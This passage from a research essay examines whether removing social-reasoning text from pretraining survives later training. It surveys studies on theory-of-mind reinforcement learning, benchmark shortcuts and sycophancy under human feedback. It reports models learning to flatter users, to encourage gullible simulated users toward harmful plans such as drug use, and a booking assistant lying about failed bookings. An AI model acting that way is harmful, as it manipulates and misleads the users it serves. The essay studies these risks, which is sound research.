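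*Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks. It found no reliable transfer, and the occasional improvements on unseen tests appeared and disappeared unpredictably during training. An earlier version of the study, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025), gives detailed figures for seven versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, each trained on a different combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM.

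Training on FANToM raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind from 27 to 91.5 percent. On OpenToM, which they had not practiced, the seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, compared with 59.2 percent before training. They also improved little on a different kind of question about FANToM's conversations, which required listing everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question. The best model scored 45.9 percent on these, up from 43 percent.

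The Hi-ToM results suggest what the models had learned instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of layers of belief.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| After training on one to three layers | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

A model that worked through each layer of belief should do worse on questions with four layers than on questions with one. Zhong and colleagues found a shortcut that probably explains why the opposite happened. If the question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, the answer is nearly always where the cake was when Amy left. This rule correctly answers 99 percent of the questions with three or four layers.

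Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in all three of the tests that Sarangi and Salam used for training, so the poor transfer may come from the data rather than from reinforcement learning. When they trained a model of the same type and size on OpenToM, where they found no shortcuts, its score rose from 67.5 to 70.4 percent on ToMATO, an unseen test of conversations, and from 62 to 71 percent on ExploreToM. Fine-tuning on the answers alone lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8 percent.

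So reinforcement learning can teach a model something that transfers, but the evidence for a broad gain is weak. The three-point gain on ToMATO is small, and the larger gain is on a test with known shortcuts.

### Feedback from raters and users

Many developers also train models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training rewards the main model for working out what people like, even if its pretraining text contained no psychology.

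The best-studied result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe how training can increase it. In their idealized account,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose the student insists that tenants always pay for new boilers, and the model would wrongly agree with her once in a thousand times. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting her, the probability of agreeing rises to 0.3 percent when β is 1 and to 13 percent when β is 5. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero. In this account, preference training brings out what a model can already do, but a faint trace is enough. Real training is messier, because a change that favors one answer also affects others.

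Language models may acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of it was already present after the models were trained to imitate sample answers. On a test of flattering personal advice, for example, this earlier stage raised Olmo 3's score from 53 to 84 percent. But leading models already shaped by human preferences wrote many of those sample answers. A filtered model could therefore learn habits that please people even if no rater judged its answers.

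People's preference for agreeable answers is also fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three collections of human judgments. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often the user deserved agreement. In a separate experiment, an AI judge rewarded a small model during training for qualities such as supportiveness. The model wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the judge rewarded the opposite qualities.

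Sycophancy is weak evidence of social ability, because a model can repeat an opinion the user has stated without understanding anything about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report a more worrying result in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted support for harmful plans, such as using drugs. A few of these users had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible, and they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The model learned to encourage the gullible users while giving the others sensible advice, even when only 2 percent of users were gullible and even when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

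The users were simulated, and the model read short descriptions of them, which is easier than inferring their traits from messages. It had also been trained on ordinary text, so it may already have known how gullible people behave. But it learned from the ratings which answers worked on them. Filtering conversations out of the pretraining data might keep a model from learning how different people respond to pressure, but user feedback would supply that information.

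Feedback from paid raters carries less of this risk. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. When a user rates an answer, the model has also read what that user wrote, so it can learn what works on people like them.

### What a model learns within a conversation

A model can also use information it reads during a conversation without any change to its parameters, as O'Brien's filtered models did with biology abstracts. A company could give a filtered chatbot a sales manual, which would restore much of the written knowledge about influencing people that the filter had removed.

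Information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. On average, the models became 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they shouldn't. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Long conversations with personal content but no profile added about 2 points.

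*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) studied two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Models mirrored a user's views more only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversations. This is encouraging for filtering, because a model that was bad at inferring what people are like would learn less about the user from a long conversation. But memory profiles, which summarize what a chatbot has learned about a user, were associated with the largest increases in agreement. If an unfiltered model wrote the profile, the filtered model would not have to infer much.

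A model can also use another model's reasoning. Zhong and colleagues took the reasoning their trained model had written about OpenToM stories, removed the final answers, and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose accuracy rose from 46 to 75 percent. A filtered model working with ordinary ones could get the same kind of help.

### New ability or hidden ability

Instructions and supplied reasoning can show that a model had more ability than its score suggested. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues asked models to write a short rule linking what a character believes to what the character will do, and then to answer. This raised the average score on four tests from 45.5 to 52.4 percent without further training. Reinforcement learning with such rules raised it to 74.2 percent. The researchers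 suspect that the training helped models connect knowledge they already had. That is plausible, but they trained and tested on the same four sets of stories, so some of the gain may come from patterns in those sets.

None of these studies can show how much of the ability was new, because every model had already been trained on ordinary stories and conversations. Llama answered 68 percent of ToMi questions correctly before any training on ExploreToM stories. The 27 points it gained afterward could reflect a better grasp of beliefs, familiarity with the format, or a shortcut.

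Studies of artificial reasoning problems avoid this difficulty by controlling what the model reads in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, but about 1 percent was enough. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning combined simple steps from pretraining into strategies the model did not have before. It failed when pretraining contained about as many of these steps but did not favor chains of them.

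If social reasoning works the same way, the effect of filtering out whole episodes of people acting on mistakes might last through reinforcement learning, even if the separate pieces remained in other text. It would not last if the filter missed some of those episodes. Whether social reasoning does work this way is very uncertain, because these problems were far simpler than social life, and ordinary text contains many related chains of events, such as someone following an outdated map.

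A direct test would be to give a filtered model and its comparison model the same post-training, then measure both on unfamiliar social tasks. If the filtered model still did worse, that would mean post-training had mostly brought out abilities left by pretraining. If it caught up, the filter would have failed in practice, whichever explanation was right. The number of examples it needed to catch up would show how careful a developer has to be.

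### What a developer would have to restrict

Until someone runs that test, a developer who wants the filter's effect to last would have to assume that each later stage can undo it. The developer would have to keep role play, emotional support and conversations with simulated users out of the sample answers. Models trained on unfiltered text could not be used to write the answers, since they would reintroduce some of what the filter removed. The developer could use human writers with strict instructions, but any example of a helpful reply to a confused person would still teach the model something about confused people.

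The developer could use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, but would have to leave out negotiation, persuasion and theory-of-mind tasks. Raters could judge whether answers are correct, without seeing who asked or saying which answer they liked. An AI judge trained on ordinary text would be risky even if it judged only correctness, because its scores could still reward tact or flattery. The developer would have to exclude user ratings entirely, because screening them is unreliable. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

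The restrictions would have to continue after release. The chatbot could not keep profiles of its users or search the web freely, and the developer would have to limit the length of conversations and control which documents companies could add. Many customers would object to losing these features, and a company that offered the model to other businesses could not easily enforce the limits.
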